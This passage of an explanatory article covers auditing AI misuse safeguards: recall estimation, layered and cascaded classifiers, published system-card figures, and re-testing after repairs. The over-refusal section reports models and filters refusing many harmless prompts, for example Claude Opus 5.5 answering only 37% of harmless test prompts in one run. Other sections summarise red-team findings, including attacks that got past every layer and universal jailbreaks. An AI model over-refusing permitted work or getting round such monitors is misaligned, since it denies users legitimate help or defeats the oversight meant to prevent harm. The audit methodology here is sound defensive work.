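| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI grader judged 10,000 answers per prompt, so even rare grading errors could affect the results. If the grader wrongly marked 1 refusal in 10,000 as harmful, a model that always refused would appear to give a harmful answer to about 63% of prompts. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader's error rate was well below 1 in 10,000, so false marks probably explain only part of the increase for the Llama and Qwen models.

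Nobody can send every test prompt 10,000 times to every new model. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which applies inverse-probability weights to answers instead of requests. They draw answers from a less safe version of the model, where harmful ones are common, and weight each by how much less likely the original model is to produce it:

estimated q = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original ÷ probability under the less safe version]

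Suppose the less safe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. In 1,000 draws from the less safe version, that answer appears about 100 times, and each appearance gets a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01%. The original would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of producing the answer at least once. In their tests, the method matched the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

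Another method from 2026 blends the original model with a less safe version in different proportions. It measures how often the blends answer a harmful prompt, using blends where answers are common, then extends the trend to the original model. The logarithm of the answer rate fell in roughly a straight line as the original's share increased. The developers claim the method is up to 30 times more efficient than plain repetition at identifying which prompts the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries, among those it refused 100 times out of 100. They tested only one model, Qwen 3 4B, and acknowledge that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

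Both methods depend on the less safe version failing in the same way as the original. If the less safe version seldom gives the original's rare harmful answers, a sample of ordinary size will probably contain none of them, and the estimate will be too low. The largest model in either set of tests, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters, so the savings are unproven for the much larger models that companies sell.

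An estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to another. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor would need estimates for many wordings of each request. An outside auditor would also need the company's help, because these methods require a less safe version of the model and the probabilities behind each answer. The estimates cover only the model's own refusals, and a separate classifier might still block the one harmful answer in a thousand.

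## Measuring safeguards that work in several stages

So far the running example has treated the safeguard as one device that stops a request or lets it pass. Real systems often combine the model's own refusals with one or more classifiers, and a company may publish a separate recall figure for each. An auditor needs to know whether these figures can be combined and, if so, how.

### Cascades and layers

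In a cascade, a cheap first check reads everything and forwards suspicious requests to a slower, stricter second check. The system blocks a request only if both checks flag it. A dangerous request that the first check overlooks never reaches the second, so

recall of a cascade = P(first flags) × P(second flags | first flags)

Both probabilities are for dangerous requests only, and the vertical bar means "given that". A cascade's recall can never be higher than the recall of its first check.

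In layers, each safeguard can stop a request by itself. A dangerous request gets through only if every safeguard misses it, so here the misses multiply:

recall of two layers = 1 − P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

One system can contain both arrangements. Suppose the safeguard in the running example consists of the model and two classifiers. The model is one layer, and the two classifiers form a cascade that serves as the other.

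| Stage | Requests received | Dangerous ones received | Dangerous ones caught | Dangerous ones let go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 700 (declined) | 300 |
| First classifier | 9,970,000 | 300 | 270 (flagged) | 30 |
| Second classifier | 200,000 | 270 | 200 (blocked) | 70 |

The classifiers' recall on the dangerous requests that reach them is 270/300 × 200/270, or 67%. The whole system's recall is 1 − 300/1,000 × 100/300, or 90%, as before.

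The second classifier lowers recall. If the first one could block requests by itself, the system would stop 970 of the 1,000 dangerous requests, but it would also block about 200,000 harmless requests that the model had answered. The second classifier clears nine in ten of those, or about 180,000, but it also causes the system to miss 70 more dangerous requests. This trade is worthwhile only if λ in the cost formula is below about 2,600. Above that, the company would do better to let the first classifier block requests directly.

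### Shared blind spots

Now suppose the auditor tests the two classifiers without the model on all 1,000 dangerous requests, including the 700 that the model declines, and they stop 880. The model misses 30% and the classifiers miss 12%, so if their failures were independent, 3.6% of dangerous requests would get past both, and the system's recall would be 96.4%. The actual recall is 90%, with 100 misses instead of 36.

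The classifiers stop 680 of the 700 requests that the model declines (97%) but only 200 of the 300 that it answers (67%). Both layers find the same requests hard. No special interaction between them is needed to produce this. Suppose that 800 of the requests are plainly worded and 200 are disguised. The model misses 120 of the plain ones and 180 of the disguised ones, while the classifiers alone miss 10 and 110. Even if the failures are independent within each group, the expected number of requests that get past both is

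800 × (120/800) × (10/800) + 200 × (180/200) × (110/200) ≈ 100

and nearly all of those are disguised.

Without an assumption about independence, testing each layer separately gives only a range for the recall of the combined system. The model misses 300 requests and the classifiers miss 120, so both could miss anywhere from 0 to 120 of the same requests. The system's recall is therefore between 88%, which is the recall of the classifiers alone, and 100%.

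In a cascade, the same kind of dependence helps. If one check flags 90% of dangerous requests and another flags 80%, a cascade of the two has a recall of 72% when their failures are independent. If the second check misses everything the first misses, the recall is 80%, because the first check's misses don't add to the second's.

Stages can also miss the same dangers because the same people defined the danger for each stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards on a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI wrote one taxonomy of biological threats and used it to train the model, build the monitors around it, and select accounts for human review. This keeps the stages consistent, but if the taxonomy omits a kind of danger, all of them may miss it.

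### Sampling each stage's discard pile

The classifiers' 67% is the right figure for calculating the present system's recall, but it is a poor description of the classifiers themselves because it depends on which requests the model refuses. The same classifiers would stop 88% if the model never refused, and their score would fall if the model refused more of the easy requests.

A score based only on the requests that earlier stages forward can also hide a failure in those stages. An auditor who labels all 200,000 requests forwarded to the second classifier will find 270 dangerous ones, of which it blocked 200, or 74%. Suppose the first classifier deteriorates and flags only 135 dangerous requests, with the same mix of easy and hard ones. The second classifier still blocks 74% of the dangerous requests it receives, but the recall of the whole system drops to 80%.

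The auditor therefore has to sample the requests that each stage cleared. In the running example, the second classifier cleared 180,000 requests, of which 70 are misses, or about 1 in 2,600. A random sample of 10,000 of these would contain about four misses. The first classifier cleared 9,770,000 requests with only 30 misses, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none, and a sample with no misses would still allow for about 2,900 among all the requests it cleared. The auditor can learn quickly that the second classifier is too lenient but needs hundreds of thousands of labels to learn much about the first. If the company checks only the requests cleared by the second classifier because that takes fewer labels, it will count 70 misses and report a recall of 93%.

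As well as sampling the discard piles, the auditor needs a random sample of the answers that users received by any route, because some requests may never have entered a stage. For example, the contractors' traffic that bypassed Anthropic's classifiers would have been in neither pile. OpenAI lists a "system reliability" of over 99.9% for each of ChatGPT agent's two monitors. If this means the share of traffic that a monitor processes, up to 1 request in 1,000 could go unchecked, or up to 10,000 requests in the running example.

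When a model refuses a request, a classifier that screens its answers has nothing dangerous to detect. To test the classifier on such requests, an auditor needs answers that comply with them. Developers can generate these with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained not to refuse. OpenAI already uses such versions to test its models' capabilities. An outside auditor would have to ask the developer to run the test or provide access to the helpful-only model.

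### Blocking an answer and banning an account

A safeguard that acts before the user sees an answer serves a different purpose from one that acts afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes several safeguards for API access to the model. The system may withhold answers from a flagged user until a monitor has cleared them, or run the monitor while the model writes and interrupt the answer partway. Staff may also review the conversation later and ban the user.

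When a safeguard interrupts an answer, the user may already have seen harmful information. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in ChatGPT agent, where users could briefly see disallowed biological information in a summary of the model's reasoning even though the system blocked the final answer. The company believes that such summaries would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm. An auditor who counts blocks in a log would record these requests as stopped, and would need to check what appeared on the user's screen to find out whether any information got through.

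Suppose reviewers in the running example later find 60 of the 100 misses and ban the accounts. The company could then say that it detected 960 of 1,000 dangerous requests, or 96%. But it still stopped only 90%, because the 60 users already have their answers.

The bans may still matter a great deal. OpenAI expects that an attacker would have to probe its models for weeks or months to cause serious biological harm. If so, a ban after a few days could end the project. When OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its review process, every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them all. That is encouraging, but people who spend their days attacking a system are much easier to notice than someone who sends 20 careful requests. An auditor judging this kind of safeguard would want to know how many dangerous answers people typically receive before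 a ban, and how often they return under another account.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that classifiers run after the fact could outperform real-time ones because they have more time and computing power. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because it found the results weren't actionable enough. This may be sensible for day-to-day security, but it gives up useful evidence about recall, since checking delivered answers with a slower, stronger classifier is one of the cheaper ways to find misses.

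### OpenAI's figures for single stages

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 98.7%, the highest OpenAI has published for one of these monitors. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help from the models and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated how a new monitor, itself a reasoning model, would have handled those conversations, and it missed 4 of them.

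If the 309 conversations were a random sample, the 95% lower bound would be about 97%. The model had presumably already given an unsafe answer in each, so the figure is close to the conditional rate that the formula for layers requires. But the monitor wasn't blocking anyone during the exercise, so the red-teamers had no reason to look for ways past it. OpenAI says the test does not cover attackers who change their approach after a block, and that the company relies on human monitoring for those cases. It also published the figure without a false-alarm rate.

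For ChatGPT agent, released three months later, OpenAI used a two-stage cascade. A fast classifier checked whether the content concerned biology. If it did, a reasoning monitor checked whether it fell into a dangerous category of the taxonomy.

| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Biology, dangerous or not | Dangerous help among other biology |
| Test material | Content representing ordinary traffic | Deliberately hard cases |
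| Source of the labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The cascade's recall on dangerous content can't be estimated by multiplying the two recall figures, which would give 80%. The first figure is the share of all biology that the classifier recognises. Its recall on dangerous biology might be higher, if such content is full of technical terms, or lower, if people disguise it. The second figure comes from a different test set, which included attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor. Because of those attacks, 83.8% doesn't show that the monitor was worse than the one with 98.7%.

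OpenAI tested the model's own training separately from the monitors. On its own, ChatGPT agent responded safely 87.9% of the time to prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, and 96.9% of the time to a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic. A safe response could be a refusal or a general answer without usable detail. GPT-5's main reasoning model scored 92.1% and 95.7% on the same sets.

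These figures can't be combined with the monitors' figures either. ChatGPT agent handled 87.9% of the red-teamers' prompts safely, leaving 12.1% for the other safeguards. If the monitors stopped 80% of those, independently of the agent's own failures, about 98% of all the prompts would end safely. But the data would also fit if the monitors caught none of them, which would leave the total at 87.9%.

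GPT-5 uses the same monitors as ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI reprinted the earlier results without retesting the monitors. But GPT-5 was trained differently and makes different mistakes, so the monitors now receive different answers. Better evidence comes from a red-teaming exercise on the Gray Swan platform, where participants made 28,367 attempts to get dangerous biological help from GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality reports of success. OpenAI sorted the reports into six kinds of attack and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitors would have blocked 58 of the 60. OpenAI judged that the other two were not dangerous and that its grading rubric had flagged them by mistake.

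This tests the monitor on what the model let through, which is the right set for calculating the system's recall. If the two exceptions were harmless, the monitor stopped 58 of 58, and the usual lower bound is 95%. But ten examples of one attack may succeed or fail together. If the exercise amounts to six independent trials, the lower bound is only 61%. An auditor would also want to know whether the reviewers examined the 58 blocked examples as critically as the two the monitor passed.

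A more recent figure looks far better but measures something different. OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of all outputs from GPT-5.4 Thinking will comply with its harassment policy, even without the rest of the safety system. Most users never ask for anything harassing, so most of those outputs are responses to harmless requests. If 0.1% of requests were for harassing content and they produced all of the violating outputs (0.0466% of the total), the model would have handled only about half of those requests safely.

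### Evidence about whole systems

Outside teams have tested OpenAI's stages together, though their results are mostly lists of successful attacks. FAR.AI spent 40 hours on ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities that each got past some layers but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. In 80 hours with GPT-5, it found one possible route through every layer, but the answers were much worse. The UK's AI Security Institute found several attacks that got past GPT-5's refusals but not the monitor, and one that evaded every layer. OpenAI was patching that one at the time of publication and argued that using it would have led to a ban.

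These attack counts don't provide a recall figure. The institute had also seen the monitors' design and the policy they enforce, which gave it a considerable advantage over an ordinary attacker.

OpenAI's systems have since gained more stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that safeguards differ between the three models in that family, so a stage figure for one may not apply to the others. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a new kind of classifier in two of the models. It reads the model's internal activity while the model writes and can pause the answer until a second check decides whether to continue. The classifier and second check form another cascade alongside the two-tier monitor. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI states that "no single safeguard is sufficient" against determined misuse. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports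 safer responses to challenging requests and fewer unnecessary refusals than for GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison shows the direction of change but doesn't give the recall of the complete system, which an auditor would still need.

BioTIER comes closer to providing one, because it counts a request as refused whether the model or a filter stopped it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that the best models refuse over 90% of its high-risk prompts through a combination of model refusals and filters. SecureBio also found that Sol's answers occasionally contained potentially hazardous information when the external safeguards were absent. The 90% figure covers whole systems, but only for prompts written in advance, with nobody trying to get around a block.

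Anthropic's evidence in its February report comes mainly from people who try to defeat its safeguards. Its classifiers read both requests and answers in real time, and the company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many different questions. On average, more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. To succeed, they have to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions. This requires getting past both the model and the classifiers, so when someone succeeds, the whole real-time system has failed.

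In 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In February 2026, it reported that it knew of none in more than six months. Participants and outside testers had privately found others, which took longer to fix than the company had hoped. Anthropic had also searched private parts of the internet and found none, but conceded that it might not have got into the right places. For pre-release test results, it refers readers to a May 2025 document, but says the classifiers have "evolved significantly" since then, so any figures in that document describe an older version of this stage.

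Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks is reasonable because failures can be linked across requests as well as across stages. Suppose a weapons project requires 20 dangerous answers, and the attacker asks for each one once. If every request independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the attacker has practically no chance of obtaining all 20. If instead one attacker in ten has a jailbreak that always works, and the safeguard stops everyone else, 10% of attackers obtain all 20. Recall is 90% in both cases. An auditor can't tell them apart from a random sample of requests without also recording which account sent each one.

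## Changing the safeguard after an audit and testing it again

When an audit finds misses, the company usually repairs the safeguard by retraining a classifier on the misses or lowering the threshold. Somebody then has to test the new version, and they may want to reuse the requests that the auditor has already labelled because labelling is so expensive.

Suppose a safeguard much worse than the one in the running example stops only 500 of the 1,000 dangerous requests. A random sample of 300,000 passed requests would contain about 15 misses. The company retrains the classifier, which now also stops those 15 but none of the other misses, so true recall is 51.5%. The old sample now contains no misses, and for a sample of that size the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 100 misses in the whole pool. The lower bound on recall therefore appears to be 515 ÷ (515 + 100), or 84%. This bound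 is invalid because the formula assumes a random sample of what the new version lets through, and the company has removed exactly the misses that the auditor found.

Lowering the threshold usually does more good, because it also stops dangerous requests that nobody has looked at. In the running example, an auditor might find three of the 100 misses, and the company might lower the threshold just far enough to stop them. If those three are a random sample of the misses, the new threshold stops about 76 of the 100 on average, and recall rises to nearly 98%. Recall measured on the old sample would be 100%, because the new threshold stops every miss found in it. In general, a threshold set by the lowest-scoring of k known misses stops about k ÷ (k + 1) of all misses.

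The known misses are still useful for checking later versions. If a new version lets one through again, something has gone wrong. Retraining can also make a classifier worse at catching requests it used to catch, so the auditor can't assume the new version still stops the original 900.

### Fixing the safeguard before anyone sees the labels

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's bounds hold only if the company settles the safeguard, and the auditor settles the audit plan, before anyone looks at the labels used for certification. The plan can let the auditor use the labels so far to choose the next request or decide when to stop, as long as its error rate has been shown in advance to hold. But nobody may use the certification labels to build, tune or choose the safeguard.

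Before certification, the company can experiment freely on a separate set of labelled requests. If the safeguard then fails certification, the company can study the misses and try again, but the next certification needs new labels because the revealed ones have become part of the design process. Even learning only that a version failed tells the company something about where the misses are, so if it redesigns the safeguard in response, it can't reuse the sample, even if it never saw the individual labels.

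Lawyers follow a similar rule, though not always strictly. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends keeping the validation sample independent of any data used to train or tune the software. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, a vendor in this field.) In a common procedure it describes, experts label a random "control set" that the software never trains on. If the software's predictions don't match the experts' labels well enough, the lawyers train it on more documents and compare again. The lawyers are therefore using the control set to decide when to stop training. A version that passes on the fifth comparison may be better than the first four, or it may just happen to do well on that control set.

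Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend that reviewers first judge each document without knowing how the software classified it. This seems especially important after a repair, when reviewers may expect to find the problem fixed.

### Choosing the best of several filters

A company can overfit to a test without training on it, by choosing the filter that scores best on it. Suppose it tests 20 filters, each with a true recall of 90%, on the same 200 dangerous prompts. Each filter stops 180 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will stop about 188, or 94%, by luck alone.

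The usual confidence interval doesn't protect against this. For a single filter that stops 188 of 200, the 95% lower bound is about 90.5%, which is above the true recall. One filter chosen in advance would score that high only 3% of the time, but with 20 independent filters, at least one would do so nearly half the time.

Real filters often share training data and miss the same prompts, which shrinks the effect. If ρ is the correlation between any two filters' scores, then approximately

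average score of the best filter ≈ 90% + 4 points × √(1 − ρ)

The best score averages 92.8% when ρ is 0.5 and 91.3% when ρ is 0.9. If all 20 filters make identical errors, the average is 90%, because there is effectively only one filter to choose. Sampling error remains, however, and 200 unusually easy prompts would make every filter look better than it is.

The simplest remedy is to test the best-scoring filter on 200 new prompts, where it will average 90% again. Alternatively, the auditor can divide the 5% error allowance among the 20 filters, so that each bound has only a 0.25% chance of being wrong. With a score of 188, the auditor could then certify a recall of about 88%. The auditor has to count every filter the company tried, including those it discarded, and may have to rely on the company for that number.

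### Nested filters that can share one sample

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow the auditor to test several filters with one sample if the company specifies the filters in advance and they are nested, meaning each filter stops everything the previous one stops and more. One classifier at several thresholds is a simple example. The auditor samples from the requests that the most lenient filter passes, since these include everything the stricter ones pass. For each filter, the auditor counts only the sampled requests that the filter would pass and the misses among them.

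The stricter filters have smaller effective samples, but the loss can be slight. If the most lenient filter stops 50,000 of ten million requests and the strictest stops 500,000, the strictest still keeps about 95% of the sample.

Testing several filters still gives several chances of a lucky result, so the auditor divides the error allowance among them. To show that elusion is below 1%, a single filter needs a clean sample of 299, and each of ten filters needs 528, less than twice as many.

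If the auditor also fixes the target in advance, they can avoid dividing the allowance and test each filter at the full 5%. The auditor starts with the strictest filter and moves to the next one only after a pass, then certifies the last filter to pass before the first failure. To certify a filter wrongly, the auditor would have to pass the first one in the sequence that truly falls short, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many filters there are.

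Testing filters in a fixed order can greatly reduce the amount of material to review. In one of their examples, three nested filters select 15%, 30% and 38% of a collection for review, and the target is that missed relevant items make up no more than 1% of the collection. The auditor reads 300 excluded items for each filter and finds nothing relevant. If the 5% error allowance is divided equally among the three filters, the upper limits on missed relevant items are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the collection, so the 30% filter passes with the least material to review. Testing in a fixed order at the full 5% would give the 15% filter a limit of 0.84%, so it would pass too, with half as much to review. But the auditor learns only whether the chosen filter met the target, and can't switch to a different target after seeing the results.

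This exception helps with thresholds but not with retraining, because nobody can specify in advance a classifier that will be trained on misses the auditor hasn't found yet.

### Stopping as soon as the estimate reaches the target

Checking the same sample repeatedly causes a similar error. In an iterative legal review, software ranks the unread documents, lawyers read the top batch, and the software learns from their decisions before ranking the rest. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) studies when such a review can stop. Lawyers often label a random sample separately and stop as soon as the review has found the target share of that sample's relevant documents.

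With a target of 80% and ten relevant documents in the sample, the review would stop after finding eight of them. If all the relevant documents are listed in the order the review would find them, the ten sampled ones divide the list into 11 stretches of equal average length. When the review reaches the eighth, it has therefore found 8/11 of the relevant documents on average, or 73%, and it falls short of 80% about two-thirds of the time. With 100 relevant documents in the sample, the average is 80/101, or 79%, so the bias is much smaller, but the review still falls short more than half the time.

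A company that lowers a threshold until its test sample shows 80% recall does the same thing, because it moves down a list of requests ranked by score. Lewis and colleagues note that their valid stopping rules could also set the cutoff for a classifier's ranking.

The first of these rules corrects the estimate and never requires more than one extra sample document. In the example, it would stop at the ninth document, where average recall is 82%. The second provides a confidence guarantee. If the sample contains r relevant documents and the target is t, the review stops at document j of the sample, where j is the smallest number for which

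P(Binomial(r, t) ≤ j − 1) ≥ 95%

A review that has found less than t of the relevant documents is unlikely to have found j of the r. The lawyers calculate j before the review starts, so they can check the results as often as they like. For a target of 80%, the rule gives these stopping points.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
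| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Lewis and colleagues measured how much work this second rule requires on nine topics from a text-classification collection, with 100 random samples of each size. A larger sample takes more labeling, but it usually reduced the worst-case total work substantially. With only 14 relevant documents in the sample, the review can't stop until it finds all of them, including the one that is hardest to find. In the worst case for one topic, it ran for 759 of a possible 805 batches. For another topic, the worst case with 14 relevant documents took 14 times as much work as the worst case with 30.

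The exception was a topic that was easy to search and covered only 0.24% of the documents. The random sample contained about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one, and the smallest sample was the cheapest.

Dangerous requests in the running example are rarer still, and a random sample contains only about one for every 10,000 harmless ones. To certify 95% recall by this rule, the auditor needs at least 59 dangerous requests, or about 590,000 labels, and the threshold has to be low enough to stop all 59. If one of them is very well disguised, the company could have to block a huge number of harmless requests to stop it. With a larger sample, the filter could miss a few of the hardest requests and still pass. The extra labelling is done once, whereas an unnecessarily low threshold blocks users' harmless requests every day.

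### Paying for another round

Drawing a fresh sample for each round avoids reusing labels, but testing repeatedly until a version passes raises the chance of a false pass. In one common legal routine, lawyers run an elusion test and stop if it finds nothing relevant. Otherwise they add the sample to the training data and test again later. Lewis and colleagues object that this process is more likely to stop on a lucky sample. If ten successive versions of a safeguard all fall just short of the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

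The auditor can prevent this by spreading one 5% allowance over all the rounds. Giving each round half of the remaining allowance keeps the total below 5% however many rounds there are. The table shows how many clean draws the auditor would need to certify 75% recall in the running example, if each new version still stops 900 dangerous requests.

| Round | Error allowance | Clean draws needed |
|---|---|---|
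| 1 | 2.5% | 122,000 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 145,000 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 168,000 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 191,000 |

A single audit with the full allowance would need 99,000 labels. The first round needs about a quarter more than that, and the fourth nearly twice as many. The auditor could instead use a confidence bound designed to hold at every sample size at once. This lets the auditor stop at any time, but the bound is usually less precise for a given number of labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari accept either approach if the auditor builds it into the plan from the start. They list finding methods that waste fewer labels over repeated rounds as an open problem.

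With written prompts, the auditor can keep some in reserve. For example, 400 dangerous prompts could make four sealed sets of 100, each used for one certification. Smaller sets give less precise results. If a safeguard stops 95% of the prompts, the lower bound on its stopping rate would be about 93% with all 400 prompts but only about 90% with a set of 100. Dividing the allowance over four rounds would lower the 90% bound further.

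A prompt is also hard to keep secret once the auditor has used it, because a company that logs its traffic will have a copy. The auditor should assume that the company can train on any prompt sent to its system, and should retire a set of prompts after using it for certification.

### Measuring over-refusal in every round

Fixing a safeguard after an audit finds misses tends to make it block more requests. In the invented example below, a company lowers its blocking threshold after each of two audits.

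| Version | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Extra harmless requests stopped per extra dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 49,100 | – |
| After first audit | 950 | 200,000 | about 3,000 |
| After second audit | 980 | 1,000,000 | about 27,000 |

The second change, which raises recall from 95% to 98%, is worthwhile only if λ, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, is at least about 27,000. The company should have to justify a value that high. An auditor who measured only recall would leave out the false alarms and report steady progress from 90% to 95% to 98%.

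This check takes almost no work because the company can count the requests each version stops without labelling them. Dangerous requests are so rare that nearly all the additional requests stopped must be harmless.

The total can still stay the same when the people affected change. For example, a retrained classifier might stop blocking novelists and start blocking virology students. The auditor therefore also needs harmless test prompts from subjects close to the boundary. If the company uses those prompts to reduce over-refusal, they are no longer a fair test of over-refusal, and the auditor needs new ones for the next round.

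### When the safeguard changes between audits

Companies also change their safeguards when no auditor has asked them to. Marshall and colleagues first tested four leading models on BioTIER in May 2026 and repeated the test on 2 July with the same prompts and grading. SecureBio then began running the test regularly and described the changes it saw in October and early November in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

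| Model | Period in 2026 | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to 2 July | 45.5% → 73.5% | within about 2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | May to 2 July | 67.2% → 52.3% | within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | May to 2 July | 80.2% → 68.0% | within about 2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to 2 July | 94.9% → 95.0% | within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | about 97–99% throughout |
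| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | about 99% throughout | 37.3% → 56.7% |

These shifts are too large to be explained by randomness in the models' answers. If SecureBio still sends each of the 144 harmless prompts ten times, the difference between two runs due to chance would have a standard deviation of at most about 2 percentage points. The share of these prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose by 19 points in a week.

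Much of the change seems to have come from filters around the models. Blocks by Google's system accounted for none of Gemini's refusals in May but almost all of them in July. SecureBio also traces the changes in Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 to how often the companies' systems blocked requests. Anthropic said in November that it had "continued to reduce false positives" in its safety classifiers, which fits the result for Opus 5.5. That change looks like an improvement, since the model still refused nearly all the dangerous prompts. Grok 4.7 gave dangerous answers more readily but answered only slightly more harmless prompts.

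For three of the four models tested in May, results on dangerous prompts had changed by 12 points or more by 2 July, roughly five to nine weeks later. If changes come at a constant rate and a quarter of results still hold after that long, a rough estimate is that half would be out of date in two and a half to four and a half weeks.

The autumn runs suggest a slower rate. They cover models from ten developers, and SecureBio singles out two models and describes most of the others as steady. If two models in ten change each month, half the results are out of date after about three months, and only about 7% still hold after a year. Both estimates rest on very few models, and SecureBio may be tracking more than ten, in which case results would stay valid longer. Even so, an annual audit looks far too infrequent.

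It would be better to tie each audit result to a date and a specific version of the whole system, including its classifiers and thresholds, and to require the company to report any change. The model's name is not enough to identify the version, because each model in the table kept its name while the safeguards around it changed. Giving results a fixed expiry date would not be safe either, because Opus 5.5 changed within a week, while Opus 4.8 refused almost exactly the same share of dangerous prompts in both runs.

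The auditor can look for unreported changes by sending the same prompts every week and starting a new audit when the results change sharply. Because the prompts stay the same, they can't cause a change in the results. This method stops working if the developer tunes its safeguard to the prompts, which is possible with BioTIER because SecureBio makes it available to developers for testing before release. Occasionally testing with a sealed set of prompts would help reveal such tuning, because the score on the familiar prompts would rise while the score on the sealed ones stayed the same.

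## Audits in which the audited company supplies the criteria

Every calculation so far has taken the criterion as given. In practice, the company that wants to pass the audit may have written it. A simple argument suggests that such an audit measures less than it appears to:

1. A recall figure depends on the criterion, the sampling frame, the labels and the safeguard's threshold.
2. The audited company chooses some of these.
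3. The company gains from a high figure.
4. The auditor cannot check the company's choices from the sample alone.
5. The figure therefore shows how well the safeguard conforms to the company's definition of danger, and does not show how much of the danger it stops.

### One safeguard under three criteria

Suppose an auditor reads all ten million requests in the running example without error and counts the dangerous ones under three criteria. The narrow criterion covers only requests that openly ask for usable help in causing serious harm. The middle one adds requests that disguise their purpose, and it gives the count of 1,000 dangerous requests used so far. The wide one also includes innocent-looking requests that form part of a harmful project.

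| Criterion | Dangerous | Stopped | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 500 | 490 | 10 | 98% |
| Middle | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Wide | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The criteria are nested, so every request that is dangerous under the narrow criterion is also dangerous under the other two. The middle criterion adds 500 requests, of which the safeguard stopped 410 (82%). The wide criterion adds another 1,000, of which the safeguard stopped 100 (10%).

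The auditor read everything, so no row has any sampling error, and the company could truthfully publish any of the three figures. In the earlier two-pool audit of 305,000 requests, the best estimate of recall was 19 points above the lower bound. The choice of criterion makes a 48-point difference in this audit, which reading more requests would not reduce.

A company can also raise its recall by widening the criterion. Suppose it decides that crude jokes about poisoning are dangerous, and the safeguard already blocks all 9,000 of them. Recall under the middle criterion rises from 90% to 99% (9,900 of 10,000), and precision rises from 1.8% to about 20%. The safeguard still misses the same 100 requests, so a broad definition does not necessarily make the audit stricter.

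### How well the premises hold

Recall is defined relative to a criterion for relevance. In the proofs by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, this criterion is a fixed function that marks each item as relevant or not, and the auditor learns about it only from the labels on sampled items. Their guarantees hold for any such function, so they apply equally to the narrow and wide criteria and give no reason to prefer either.

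The company makes more of the choices in some audits than in others. It sets the threshold and normally keeps the log, but it does not always write the criterion. SecureBio, for example, wrote both the criterion and the prompts for BioTIER, so the developers controlled little except their own safeguards.

The company wants a high figure, but it has other interests too. Over-refusal drives customers away, a false claim may cause trouble later, and engineers need a test that reveals gaps. A company could satisfy all of these interests by running a strict test internally and publishing a lenient one.

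Lawsuits provide some evidence of how this interest affects labels. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe a search through more than 300 million documents from a collapsed Irish insurance company, with experienced barristers as the reviewers. The researchers argue that people reading an elusion sample have an incentive to mark few documents as relevant, because each one lowers the recall figure. They also argue that these readers apply a stricter standard than in the main review, perhaps without realising it.

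For six categories of document, the team compared an elusion test with a fuller test that also counted relevant documents the reviewers had mislabelled. When the original reviewers ran the elusion test, it gave a higher recall than the fuller test in five of the six, by up to 32 points. Part of that gap must come from the mislabelled documents, which an elusion test does not count.

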